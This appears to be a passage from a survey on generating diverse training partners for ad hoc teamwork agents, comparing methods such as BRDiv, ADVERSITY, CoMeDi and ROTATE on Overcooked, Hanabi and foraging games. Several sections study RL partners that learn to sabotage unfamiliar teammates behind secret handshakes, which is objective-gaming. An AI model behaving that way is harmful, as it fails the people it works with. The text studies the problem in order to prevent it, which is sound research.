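Random play produces the easy convention in a quarter of games and the hard one in 1 of 64. A method that rewards differences in behaviour can meet its objective with two versions of the easy convention, since the four free moves allow 16 versions. This happened in almost all of the ten runs. An ego agent trained with the resulting partners would score nothing with a partner who follows the hard convention.

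### Rewarding incompatibility

The alternative is to measure differences by the score. If two partners can swap teammates without losing anything, the differences between them don't matter for the task. *Adversarial diversity* therefore trains each new partner to maximise

self-play return − λ × cross-play return

where self-play is with its own training teammate, cross-play is with the teammates of other partners, and λ is a positive weight. In the game above, suppose one pair has already learned the easy convention and λ is 1. A second pair that learns it too gets its self-play score minus an equal cross-play score, which is zero. A pair that learns the hard convention keeps its whole score, because its cross-play return is zero. Sarkar and colleagues found that the second pair now learned the hard convention reliably.

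*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) applies this objective to a whole population at once. Its method, LIPO, also encourages small variations within each partner's way of playing. LIPO found more solutions than earlier methods in several games with multiple goals, and ego agents trained with its partners were more robust in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. *n-LIPO*, by the same three researchers, extends the method to teams of more than two.

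Rahman and colleagues' version, BRDiv, trains K partners together with a dedicated best response to each. The returns go into a K-by-K table, with partners as rows and responses as columns. The diagonal holds each partner's return with its own response. After collecting terms, the BRDiv score is

(2K − 1) × (sum of the diagonal) − 2 × (sum of all other entries)

In the landmark example, suppose a meeting is worth 1. If two partners both walk to A, every entry in the table is 1 and the score is 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2. If one walks to A and the other to B, the off-diagonal entries are 0 and the score is 6.

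Rahman and colleagues generated partners with BRDiv and with earlier methods, trained an ego agent on each set, and tested these agents with hand-written partners. BRDiv did best overall in Level-Based Foraging and in a game where two agents must meet in one of four corners. In these games, a set's BRDiv score also correlated strongly with how well the ego agent did (0.80 and 0.77). But BRDiv was no longer the best method in a cooking game where many of the hand-written partners could do only part of the job. BRDiv requires every partner to score highly with at least one teammate, which excludes the beginners that made FCP work.

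The objective can also overlook a partner who gets along tolerably with everyone. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2024), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, use this game:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Partner B | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Partner C | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each partner has a different best response, so an ego agent should train with all three. The full set has a BRDiv score of 5 × 22 − 2 × 16 = 78. Replacing partner C with a second copy of partner A raises the score to 5 × 26 − 2 × 20 = 90. In the experiments, both BRDiv and LIPO found responses to only two of the three partners. Rahman, Cui and Stone fixed this with an algorithm based on their theory of *minimum coverage sets*. It requires only that each partner do slightly better with its own response than with any other, and it found responses to all three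 partners.

### Why incompatible partners learn to sabotage

The more serious problem is that a partner can be incompatible with others on purpose. Training leads there in a few steps:

1. The partner trains in two kinds of episode. With its own teammate, it gains when the team scores. With anyone else, it gains when the team fails.
2. Other teammates behave a little differently from its own, so the partner can learn to tell which kind of episode it is in.
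3. It can then cooperate fully with its own teammate and wreck the game with everyone else. Wrecking the game costs it nothing in self-play, where its teammate never behaves like a stranger.
4. The sooner it recognises a stranger, the more damage it can do. Training therefore favours an early, cheap signal, which is the handshake mentioned earlier.

Sarkar and colleagues describe how this sabotage might look in Overcooked. One cook starts by putting a plate in an odd place. If its partner is the teammate it trained with, the partner picks up the plate and the two go on to make soup. A partner it hasn't trained with keeps fetching onions, and the cook spends the rest of the game getting in the way.

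Suppose three partners cook in exactly the same way, but each has its own secret first move. Each cooperates with a teammate who makes that move, for a return of 10, and blocks any other teammate, for a return of 0. The table compares them with three partners who cook identically but have no secret move, and with three who follow different routines without trying to block anyone and still get a return of 4 with each other's teammates.

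| Three partners who | Return with own teammate | Return with other teammates | BRDiv score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook identically | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Follow different routines in good faith | 10 | 4 | 102 |
| Cook identically after a secret move | 10 | 0 | 150 |

With returns between 0 and 10, no set of three can score above 150. The saboteurs therefore count as perfectly diverse, although an ego agent that trains with them learns only one way to cook and three passwords. It may not even learn the passwords. Overcooked has six actions, so an agent that moves at random enters a one-move password once in six tries on average, but a five-move password only once in 7,776. Rahman, Cui and Stone also point out that the ego agent has to find the right sequence by chance before it gets any reward to learn from.

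Partners like these also pass a competence test and keep the ego agent's regret high. Wang and colleagues later addressed this problem in ROTATE by measuring regret from individual states within an episode.

Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against ruling out saboteurs, because real teammates might behave that way. The issue never arose in their own experiments, because partners couldn't see their teammates' actions and so couldn't develop a handshake. Some real teams do use passwords, but practising a few doesn't help an agent with a new one, and the number of possible passwords is unlimited.

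### Three marks of a reasonable partner

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, wanted a pool of skilled and varied Hanabi players for testing ad hoc teamwork. They noticed that agents trained to be incompatible threw games on purpose, and set out three marks of a reasonable policy:

- *Symmetry equivariance*. If two interchangeable things swap places, the policy's behaviour swaps with them. For example, if every red card became blue and every blue card red, a reasonable player would treat the new blue cards as it had treated the red ones.
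- *No sabotage*. The policy doesn't deliberately lower the score when it meets a stranger.
- *Graceful degradation*. The policy does worse with unfamiliar partners, but its score falls gradually as their habits diverge from its own. It does not drop to zero with everyone.

The first mark is included because a separate training run is unlikely to make the same arbitrary choice. It is the most debatable of the three because people often make arbitrary choices. For example, a cook who always circles a symmetrical kitchen clockwise fails this test, but an agent that can't work with that cook isn't much use.

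Cui and colleagues call these marks informal and have no general way to check them, but the second can be measured in Hanabi. A player who tries to play a card that doesn't fit on any stack loses the team one of its three lives, and losing all three ends the game with a score of zero. Players can often deduce from hints that a card can't be played yet. Cui and colleagues count it as sabotage when a player tries to play such a card anyway.

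### ADVERSITY

The ADVERSITY method starts from an existing agent, the *repulser*, and trains a new agent whose conventions clash with the repulser's. The method builds on off-belief learning, a technique for preventing arbitrary conventions. In ordinary self-play, an agent might happen to give a certain hint more often when its teammate holds a playable card. The teammate starts to read the hint as "play this", the team scores, and the habit sticks, although the hint's literal content doesn't show that the card is playable. Off-belief learning prevents this by calculating rewards in an imagined game where the hidden cards don't depend on the agent's habits.

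ADVERSITY repeats the following steps at every turn of a game that the new agent plays with itself:

1. The new agent chooses a move.
2. The training program picks an imaginary teammate, which is the repulser with probability λ and otherwise the new agent.
3. It redraws the hidden cards to fit what the player has seen. If the teammate is the repulser, it assumes the repulser made all the earlier moves. Otherwise it assumes a more basic version of the new agent made them or, for the most basic version, a random player.
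4. It makes the chosen move in this imagined game and lets the teammate reply. The new agent receives the team's reward if the teammate is itself, and the negative of that reward if the teammate is the repulser.
5. The real game continues with the chosen move.

The new agent can't tell which teammate it will get, so sabotage no longer raises its expected reward. Suppose λ is 0.25 and a bad move loses the team one point with either teammate. The agent is penalized for losing a point with its own copy but rewarded for losing one with the repulser, so its expected reward is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. Now suppose it gives a hint that helps its own copy score a point but misleads the repulser into losing one. Its expected reward is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1. Only moves that the two teammates interpret differently are worth making for the sake of diversity.

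Cui and colleagues trained seven versions of each new agent in two batches, training all the versions in a batch at the same time. They set λ to 0.25 for the most basic version and lowered it by 0.08 for each successive version, stopping at zero. The top versions therefore had no incentive to fail with the repulser, but they learned conventions from the versions below them.

The experiments used four repulsers. Rank Bot prefers hints about rank, Color Bot prefers hints about colour, Clone Bot imitates human players, and the fourth was trained with off-belief learning alone. For comparison, Cui and colleagues trained agents with a simplified form of LIPO, in which the agent plays a quarter of its games with the repulser and tries to lose them. They trained three agents per repulser with each method.

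| Repulser | Method | Self-play score | Score with repulser | Score between training runs | Sabotages per game with repulser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | Simplified LIPO | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.36 |
| Rank Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.2 | 1.9 | 24.1 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | Simplified LIPO | 23.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.14 |
| Color Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.0 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | Simplified LIPO | 23.9 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 2.17 |
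| Clone Bot | ADVERSITY | 23.9 | 7.5 | 21.4 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief learning | Simplified LIPO | 23.8 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 2.04 |
| Off-belief learning | ADVERSITY | 24.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 0.09 |

Simplified LIPO and ADVERSITY both produced excellent players that did badly with most of the repulsers. The simplified LIPO agents did badly because they sabotaged the games, and they also sabotaged games with partners they had never trained with, about 1.6 times per game. They were responsible for 2.67 of the three lives lost in a game, while ADVERSITY agents were responsible for 1.42, which is close to half. ADVERSITY's sabotage rate is about the same as the rate of risky bets and mistakes when an off-belief agent plays with itself.

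ADVERSITY agents also lost points gradually. One agent trained to differ from Rank Bot scored 2.2 with Rank Bot, 9.8 with Clone Bot and about 20 with each of the other two bots. It had learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards. This convention does differ from Rank Bot's, although the agent's high score with Color Bot suggests the pool already contained a similar style.

The results for the off-belief repulser are weaker than they look from the averages. The three ADVERSITY agents trained to differ from it scored 1.7, 5.5 and 20.0 when paired with it, so one of them was hardly incompatible. They also scored only 8.3 with one another, so the method doesn't reliably produce the same conventions.

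Cui and colleagues say the main limitation of ADVERSITY is the amount of computation it needs, which makes it hard to produce a large pool of partners. It also works only in turn-based games where players see each other's actions and there is hidden information for the method to redraw.

### Mixed-play

In Overcooked both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing to redraw, and a plate in an odd place shows at once that the teammate missed a signal. Sarkar and colleagues developed CoMeDi for games like this. It trains conventions one at a time, the first by ordinary self-play. For each later one, it finds the earlier convention that works best with it, and maximises

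self-play return − α × cross-play return + β × mixed-play return

*Mixed-play* is the new ingredient, and each episode has two phases:

1. Up to a random time step, each player's action comes at random from the new convention or the earlier one. Rewards in this phase don't count.
2. From then on, both players follow the new convention, and the new convention gains when the team scores.

In the secret-move example, the second phase will often begin after someone has missed the signal. A partner that blocks its teammate at that point loses reward, so a missed signal no longer reliably indicates that the partner gains from the team's failure.

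Whether training still rewards sabotage depends on the weights. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line of five spots and each must move one or two spots at each of two time steps. They earn a point for landing on the same spot, lose a little for being apart, and lose more if someone steps off the end, which also ends the game. The best possible score is 2. The first convention usually broke ties by going right, so the ideal second convention would go left. The table shows the second convention for different values of β.

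| β | Self-play score | Score with first convention | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score | Score with a hand-written partner that goes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% | 1.23 |

Players trained without mixed-play stepped off the line in 16% of games with an unfamiliar partner, though that move is never sensible. With too much mixed-play, the second convention partly copied the first. The best mixed-play value, 0.5, gave perfect self-play and the highest score with the partner that goes left.

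For a test with people, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight Overcooked conventions and trained one ego agent to imitate all of them while also practising with itself. They trained two more agents the same way, one on conventions generated without mixed-play and the other on conventions from a method that rewards different actions. Twenty-five people played 40-second rounds with each of the three agents and with an ordinary self-play agent.

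| Average soups per round | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Rewarding different actions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

In Coordination Ring, training with partners that were trained only to be incompatible raised the score by 0.4 soups over self-play. Adding mixed-play, which removes the incentive to sabotage, raised it by another 1.2, so it helped more than incompatibility did. In simulations with other held-out partners, CoMeDi beat the version without mixed-play in eight of ten pairings.

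Sarkar and colleagues also report that CoMeDi did better than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring. This is weak evidence, because the expert played with only eight other people, in person, and the difference in that layout was barely statistically significant.

The variety of conventions can't fully explain CoMeDi's success with people. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 players mostly followed the first convention, the one from ordinary self-play, and five of the eight conventions were nobody's main choice. Yet the self-play agent did worst. Sarkar and colleagues partly credit CoMeDi's ability to cope when people depart from a convention. It still had trouble with some departures, as in Cramped Room, where some agents picked up an onion when the person needed them to fetch a plate, and then stood holding it.

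Mixed-play relies on handshakes lowering the players' reward. If players can exchange a signal that has no effect on the game, they can repeat it at every time step. A partner can then recognise its teammate as soon as the second phase begins, cooperate, and still sabotage strangers. Lauffer and colleagues later found that CoMeDi still produces sabotage in some games.

### Partners who insist on one way of playing

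Making partners more accommodating can also go too far. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, argue that good training partners must be specialists. They judge a population by some feature of each episode, such as which recipe the team completed, and define three measures:

- *Diversity* is the entropy of that feature across the whole population, which is high if the population as a whole completes many recipes equally often.
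- *Specialization* is the negative of the average entropy for each partner and its training teammate. It is highest if each pair always completes the same recipe.
- *Overfitness* is the share of episodes that partners fail when paired with an *oracle generalist*, a reference agent that can work with every solution.

Suppose there are four recipes and four partners. If each partner has its own recipe and always makes it, diversity is 2 bits and specialization is 0, its maximum. If every partner makes all four recipes equally often, diversity is still 2 bits but specialization falls to −2. Adding diversity and specialization gives the *mutual information* between partner and recipe, which measures how much knowing the partner helps predict what the team will cook. It is 2 bits in the first case and 0 in the second.

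Charakorn and colleagues found that ego agents trained with unspecialized partners were less robust. This is probably because a partner that goes along with any recipe lets the ego agent always cook the one it prefers, so the ego agent never has to learn to follow its partner's choice.

These measures help explain the trade-off between the earlier methods. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* reports that training for low cross-play scores produces partners that are diverse and specialized but overfit. The secret-move partners are an extreme case, because they would fail every episode with a generalist that didn't know their secret moves. Mixed-play makes partners less overfit, but they may lose their specialization.

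The proposed remedy, SpecTRL, keeps the incompatible partners as teachers. New partners train alongside them for the ordinary reward, so they learn to draw cooperative behaviour out of the teachers and have no reason to sabotage anyone. This removed the overfitness, and a variant in which the new partners also imitate their teachers did so while preserving diversity. The tests of both the measures and the remedy used recipes, which are easy to list. In a game without such a list, the designer must decide which features of play count as different solutions, and also needs a generalist to test with.

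Recent work varies the partners in other ways. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an ego agent with partners whose abilities have hidden limits, so it must find out what each one can do. *PopGen* creates partners from written descriptions of behaviour. In its Overcooked experiments, every training pool held eight partners, copied from a smaller number of distinct ones. Going from three to four distinct partners raised the ego agent's score with new partners by 34%, and the gains levelled off after that.

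FCP and CoMeDi remain common baselines, but researchers still disagree about how to measure diversity. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares populations by how much their members' action probabilities differ in the same situations. By this measure, FCP's population is about as diverse as the one the paper's own method produces. But the measure also counts two partners as different when they take different routes to the same landmark, so it can't show how many different responses an ego agent would have to learn.

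## Generating partners that maximise the agent's regret

LIPO, BRDiv and CoMeDi all finish building their partners before the ego agent starts to learn, so the partners differ from one another but are not tailored to the ego agent's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' method, ROTATE, makes partners one at a time and aims each one at the ego agent's current weaknesses. It trains a new partner to maximise the ego agent's regret, then trains the ego agent to do better, and repeats this 20 or 30 times.

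### Why regret, and why only competent partners

Regret is useful here because the designer doesn't know who the test partners will be. Suppose an ego agent's worst-case regret over some set of partners is 5 points. With each partner in the set, it earns at most 5 points less than a best response would. So for any distribution over these partners, its average return is at most 5 points below the average from playing a best response to each one, which no policy can beat. An agent with low worst-case regret is therefore close to optimal for every mix of these partners. An agent with zero regret is optimal for every mix, but zero regret is often impossible, as it was in the game with partners C, D and E.

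The guarantee covers only the partners in the set, so the designer still has to decide who belongs in it. Like Stone and colleagues, Wang and colleagues admit only competent partners, here meaning those that can earn some minimum return with a best response. They show why with this game:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

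If the ego agent plays A with probability p, its regret is 0 when the partner plays X and 1 − p when the partner plays Y. A partner that maximises regret therefore plays Y, which is also the worst action for the team whatever the ego agent does. Such partners are unlikely to appear in a test of ad hoc teamwork, and the ego agent learns little from them.

The remedy is to pay the partner for being competent as well. It now maximises

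regret + λ × (its return with a best response)

In the game above, X is worth 5λ to the partner and Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so the partner plays X whenever λ is above 0.25.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let R_max be the highest return that any partner can earn with a best response, and R_min the lowest that any partner can earn with the current ego agent. The proof has three steps:

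1. The most competent possible partner would score at least λ × R_max, because regret is never negative. The partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much.
2. Its regret is its return with a best response minus its return with the ego agent, and the second of these is at least R_min.
3. Putting the two together, its return with a best response is at least (λ × R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1).

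The bound is conservative. If the ego agent always plays B, R_max is 5 and R_min is 0, so the formula gives 4 as the λ needed to guarantee a competence of 4 points, although any λ above 0.25 is enough.

### Regret from the start and regret along the way

Like the partners with secret first moves, a partner can pass this competence test and still ruin the game when it plays with strangers. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow corridor. It cooks well until someone comes too close, then makes a safety stop and blocks the kitchen for the rest of the episode. A best-response partner keeps its distance from the robot and never triggers the stop, so the robot looks fully competent.

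The robot may have learned to stop because its designers put safety first, or because its training rewarded it for raising the ego agent's regret. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage as a property of the training objective. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by becoming incompetent in states that it reaches with the ego agent. A partner is incompetent in a state if even the best possible teammate would do badly with it from that point on. A partner that does badly with the ego agent but isn't incompetent is desirable, since it has probably learned a convention that the ego agent doesn't know. Designers can use this definition to choose an objective, but not to determine whether a particular test partner is a saboteur.

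*Per-trajectory regret* is regret measured from the start of an episode. *Per-state regret* is measured from all the states that the partner visits, half of them reached with its best response and half with the ego agent. To measure it, ROTATE sometimes changes the partner's teammate partway through an episode. The table shows the weight of each kind of play in the two objectives, including the competence rewards.

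| Teammate so far | Teammate from now on | Weight in per-trajectory objective | Weight in per-state objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best response | 1 + λ | 1 + λ₂ |
| Ego agent | Ego agent | −1 | −1 |
| Ego agent | Best response | 0 | 1 + λ₁ |
| Best response | Ego agent | 0 | −1 |

Because of the third row, blocking lowers the partner's objective. Suppose a partner earns 10 with its best response, and an ego agent has just made a wrong first move. The ego agent earns 0 if the partner blocks and 4 if the partner carries on in good faith. Under the per-trajectory objective, carrying on lowers the partner's objective by 4 with no offsetting gain, because its best response never makes that first move. Under the per-state objective, the best response may take over after the wrong move. Blocking would then forfeit the 10 points the two could earn together, so carrying on raises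 the partner's objective by 10 × (1 + λ₁) − 4, which is at least 6, compared with blocking.

The fourth row discourages partners that differ only in a password. The next table compares two kinds of blocker with a partner that follows an unfamiliar routine in good faith. All three earn 10 with their best response. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table leaves out the first move and the small amount of reward lost before a teammate takes over.

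| Partner | Per-trajectory regret | Regret in states reached with ego agent | Regret in states reached with best response | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks unless the first move is right, then cooks in the usual way | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| Demands a new secret move at every step | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 |
| Follows an unfamiliar routine in good faith | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 12 |

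Per-trajectory regret ranks both blockers above the good-faith partner, and rewarding competence doesn't change that because all three partners are equally competent from the start. Per-state regret ranks the good-faith partner first, but its lead over the second blocker is small and would disappear if the ego agent already handled the unfamiliar routine fairly well. If the ego agent earned 7 with that routine, for example, the last figure would be 6. This is why ROTATE also needs λ₁, which rewards only partners that remain competent after the ego agent's mistakes. With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 1, the three totals in the table become 10, 20 and 32.

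ROTATE still has a loophole because it never returns control to the best response after the ego agent takes over and makes a wrong move. A partner that blocks only in states reached this way is not penalised. The harm is probably limited, since the ego agent's own training always begins at the start of an episode.

Wang and colleagues prove a competence bound for the per-state objective too. If Λ is the sum of λ₁ and λ₂, the partner's average return with a best response, over the states in training, is at least

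(Λ × R_max + 2 × R_min) / (Λ + 2)

with R_max and R_min now averaged over visited states. In Level-Based Foraging, where both weights were 4, this puts the partner at least 80% of the way from R_min to R_max. The bound applies to an average, so it allows some states where the partner is useless. It also assumes that training finds the partner with the highest possible score, which neural networks don't guarantee. Two of the 30 partners in one Level-Based Foraging population simply stood idle.

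### The training loop and the population buffer

ROTATE repeats five steps:

1. Freeze the ego agent, and create a new partner and a new best response with random initial networks.
2. Have the partner play all four kinds of episode in the table of weights. For a change of teammate, restart the simulator from a saved state.
3. Train the best response to earn as much as possible, including from states that the ego agent reached. Train the partner on the per-state objective. Go back to step 2 until this round's training budget runs out.
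4. Add the partner to the *population buffer*, which holds every partner made so far.
5. Train the ego agent with partners drawn from the buffer with equal probability, then start again at step 1.

The ego agent has a memory, so it can work out during an episode which kind of partner it has met. The partner and best-response policies act only on the current state.

Without the buffer, the ego agent would train only with the newest partner and could forget how to work with earlier ones. It might then alternate between two conventions, with each new partner exploiting the one the ego agent had just abandoned. Removing the buffer lowered the ego agent's score with unfamiliar partners in five of the six test tasks.

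Wang and colleagues sampled partners from the buffer with equal probability, rather than concentrating on the hardest ones as Villin and colleagues' adversary does, because they wanted to avoid the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues had described. Training can still be challenging for the ego agent, because the next round can always produce another partner with a convention the agent hasn't learned.

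Wang and colleagues trained new ego agents from scratch on ROTATE's finished population of partners. These agents matched the original ones in three tasks and did worse in the other three. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from which partners ROTATE produces, and some from the order in which the ego agent meets them.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

The tests used Level-Based Foraging and the five original Overcooked kitchens. In this version of Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a 7-by-7 grid had to work together to collect each of three items of food. Every task had 9 to 13 test partners, and each ego agent played 64 episodes with each partner. Wang and colleagues ran six trials for the main comparison and three for the other experiments.

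ROTATE's rivals included FCP, BRDiv and CoMeDi, along with three methods that also respond to weaknesses as they appear:

- *COLE* adds one policy at a time to a population, training it mostly with the existing policies that are hardest to work with.
- *PAIRED*, originally a method for designing training environments, trains the partner, its best response and the ego agent all at once. It uses per-trajectory regret and keeps no buffer.
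- *Minimax Return* follows the same loop as ROTATE, but its partners try to minimise the ego agent's return. They have no reason to be competent.

All the methods except FCP learned from the same amount of experience. FCP used about 110 partners per task, slightly more than in its original experiments. The table shows the average percentage of food collected in Level-Based Foraging and the average points in Overcooked.

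| Method | Level-Based Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 89.5 | 175.1 | 251.7 | 83.2 | 115.5 | 107.0 |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145.2 | 168.3 | 71.7 | 111.6 | 103.5 |
| COLE | 82.5 | 127.1 | 172.7 | 50.0 | 101.6 | 77.7 |
| FCP | 77.9 | 129.0 | 181.6 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| BRDiv | 77.2 | 100.3 | 175.0 | 44.8 | 66.8 | 87.2 |
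| PAIRED | 63.8 | 85.8 | 186.2 | 75.3 | 101.6 | 50.5 |
| Minimax Return | 19.0 | 107.9 | 258.6 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 36.3 |

ROTATE came first in five of the six tasks. Its lead was large in Cramped Room, but CoMeDi came within 4 points of it in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In Counter Circuit, ROTATE's median score relative to the best achievable return equalled PAIRED's.

Minimax Return did worst in Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination, where an agent can achieve nothing alone. M3DDPG had failed for the same reason in Phan and colleagues' experiments. But Minimax Return came first in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen divided into two halves that each have everything one cook needs. The hostile partner couldn't bring the ego agent's score down to zero, and the ego agent learned to make soup by itself.

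Cooks in Asymmetric Advantages do better by dividing the work than by working alone. The onions are closer to the pots on one side and the delivery point is closer on the other, so the best teams have one cook fill the pots and the other serve. The most cooperative test partners could reach 300 to 380 points with a good teammate, but Minimax Return was weaker with them than with hand-written and BRDiv partners. Its high average in this kitchen is therefore evidence of self-reliance more than of cooperation. A designer who tested only here would wrongly conclude that training with hostile partners is the best way to prepare an agent to work with friendly ones.

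Wang and colleagues also compared the agents by the return each earned with its worst test partner, as a share of the best return known to be possible with that partner. ROTATE again led in five tasks and came second in Asymmetric Advantages. In the five kitchens, its worst results were only 34% to 56% of the best known return, so ROTATE reduces failures with unfamiliar partners but does not eliminate them.

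To estimate roughly how the agents would do with people, the team paired them with a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The scores below are relative to what two copies of this model score together.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| CoMeDi | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
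| PAIRED | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Minimax Return | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| FCP | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

ROTATE had the highest score in only two of the five kitchens, but it was at or near the top in all five, while each of the other methods did badly in at least one. No people took part, so these scores may not predict how well the methods work with human partners. FCP scored only 0.24 in Cramped Room, although FCP agents did well with people in Strouse and colleagues' study.

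### How much the per-state objective matters

Wang and colleagues built a game to look for sabotage directly. It lasts up to five rounds, and in each round two agents each choose H, T or S. They can cooperate in two ways, one using H and the other T. If either agent chooses S, the team loses a point and the game ends. Both agents remember every earlier move, so a partner has many chances to check for a secret sequence.

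In more than a third of the game's 341 possible decision situations, partners trained on per-trajectory regret were almost certain to choose S, while partners trained by ROTATE almost never chose it in any. Rewarding competence helped much less when the objective measured regret only from the start of the game. Even with λ = 5, the average probability of S was 0.21, whereas the per-state version reached zero with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0. With λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 5, the probability was 0.08, which fits the role of λ₁ in the blocking example.

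The difference was smaller in the six main tasks. ROTATE beat both a version that used plain per-trajectory regret and one that used CoMeDi's mixed-play in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the competence reward to the per-trajectory version narrowed the gap in four of the six tasks, and Wang and colleagues accept that this simpler fix was enough to reduce sabotage there. The evidence for measuring regret at every state therefore comes largely from a game designed to make sabotage easy.

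Raising λ₁ and λ₂ produced more competent partners that were easier to work with. This improved results with unfamiliar partners in Level-Based Foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, but moderate weights worked best in the other three kitchens, which is consistent with Charakorn and colleagues' argument for specialist partners. The final weights ranged from 9 and 0 in Asymmetric Advantages to 10 and 10 in Coordination Ring, and they cannot be chosen in advance from theory.

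Wang and colleagues also inspected the partners that ROTATE generated for Counter Circuit and found six conventions, such as passing onions across the counter, carrying them round by the left-hand path, or doing the whole job alone. They saw no blocking or hoarding. To check for passwords, they replaced some of each best response's actions with random ones. The average return was 141 with no random actions, 140 with 10%, 136 with 20% and 102 with 50%. If a partner had relied on a password, its return would have collapsed suddenly, although an average over the whole population could hide one or two such partners.

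Errors in the regret estimates are harder to rule out. ROTATE has to train each best response, and a weak one makes the partner's regret look smaller than it is. Retraining the best responses for five of the Counter Circuit partners, with twice the usual budget, produced about the same scores on average, but for one partner the new response earned 23 points more. This is a large error when regret in that kitchen typically peaks at 25 to 50 points. Training every partner and best response from scratch also takes a lot of compute, although the amount grows in proportion to the number of partners, rather than with its square as in BRDiv and CoMeDi.

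### How far the test results can be trusted

The composition of the test set affects the ranking. Of the 60 test partners across all six tasks, 20 came from ordinary cooperative training, 18 came from BRDiv, and 22 were hand-written. FCP did best with the cooperatively trained partners, which resemble those it trains with, and CoMeDi's strong results in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination also depended on them. A test set made up mostly of these partners would have favoured both methods.

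BRDiv partners are a more awkward choice for testing, because BRDiv's objective is close to per-trajectory regret and they might therefore favour agents trained on regret. Two results count against this. Agents trained with BRDiv partners never finished higher than third, even in Forced Coordination, where five of the nine test partners came from BRDiv. ROTATE also had the highest average in Counter Circuit, which had no BRDiv test partners. However, BRDiv was at a disadvantage, because its agents trained with only three or four partners per task. Larger populations failed because most of their members never learned to score. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the BRDiv test partners by hand so that they wouldn't be too hostile, so what counts as good faith in this test set is partly their judgment.

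All six main tasks have two players who can see everything. Wang and colleagues tried two extensions, both in Level-Based Foraging, and compared ROTATE only with CoMeDi. With two ego agents and two partners, ROTATE scored 0.89 and CoMeDi 0.67. In the other extension, agents could see only two squares in each direction. This is a problem for ROTATE because a best response that takes over partway through hasn't seen what happened earlier and can't use another agent's memory. Giving all the agents a shared model that predicts the hidden parts of the grid raised ROTATE's score from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.70 for CoMeDi. The model located hidden food correctly only about 42% of the time, so its predictions didn't need to be very accurate to help. Nobody knows yet whether this would work in a game like Hanabi, where hidden information is the main difficulty.

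### Choosing partners by learnability

A method that measures regret has to train a best response for every partner. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) introduces Unsupervised Partner Design (UPD), which avoids this training. UPD makes each partner by randomly mixing the ego agent's policy with random behaviour that favours some actions over others. It then scores the partner by *learnability*, which is high when the ego agent's results with that partner vary a lot. UPD keeps no population and trains no partners, but its partners still improve as the ego agent does.

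Variation suggests that the ego agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it has something to learn and some successes to learn from. If an episode ends in either success or failure, and the ego agent succeeds with probability q, the variance of the result is q(1 − q). This is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. The table compares this variance with regret for five imaginary partners.

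| Partner | Ego agent's success rate | Best response's success rate | Regret | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes success impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a convention the ego agent has never managed | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Follows a convention the ego agent has half learned | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ruins half of all episodes at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Follows a convention the ego agent knows well | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

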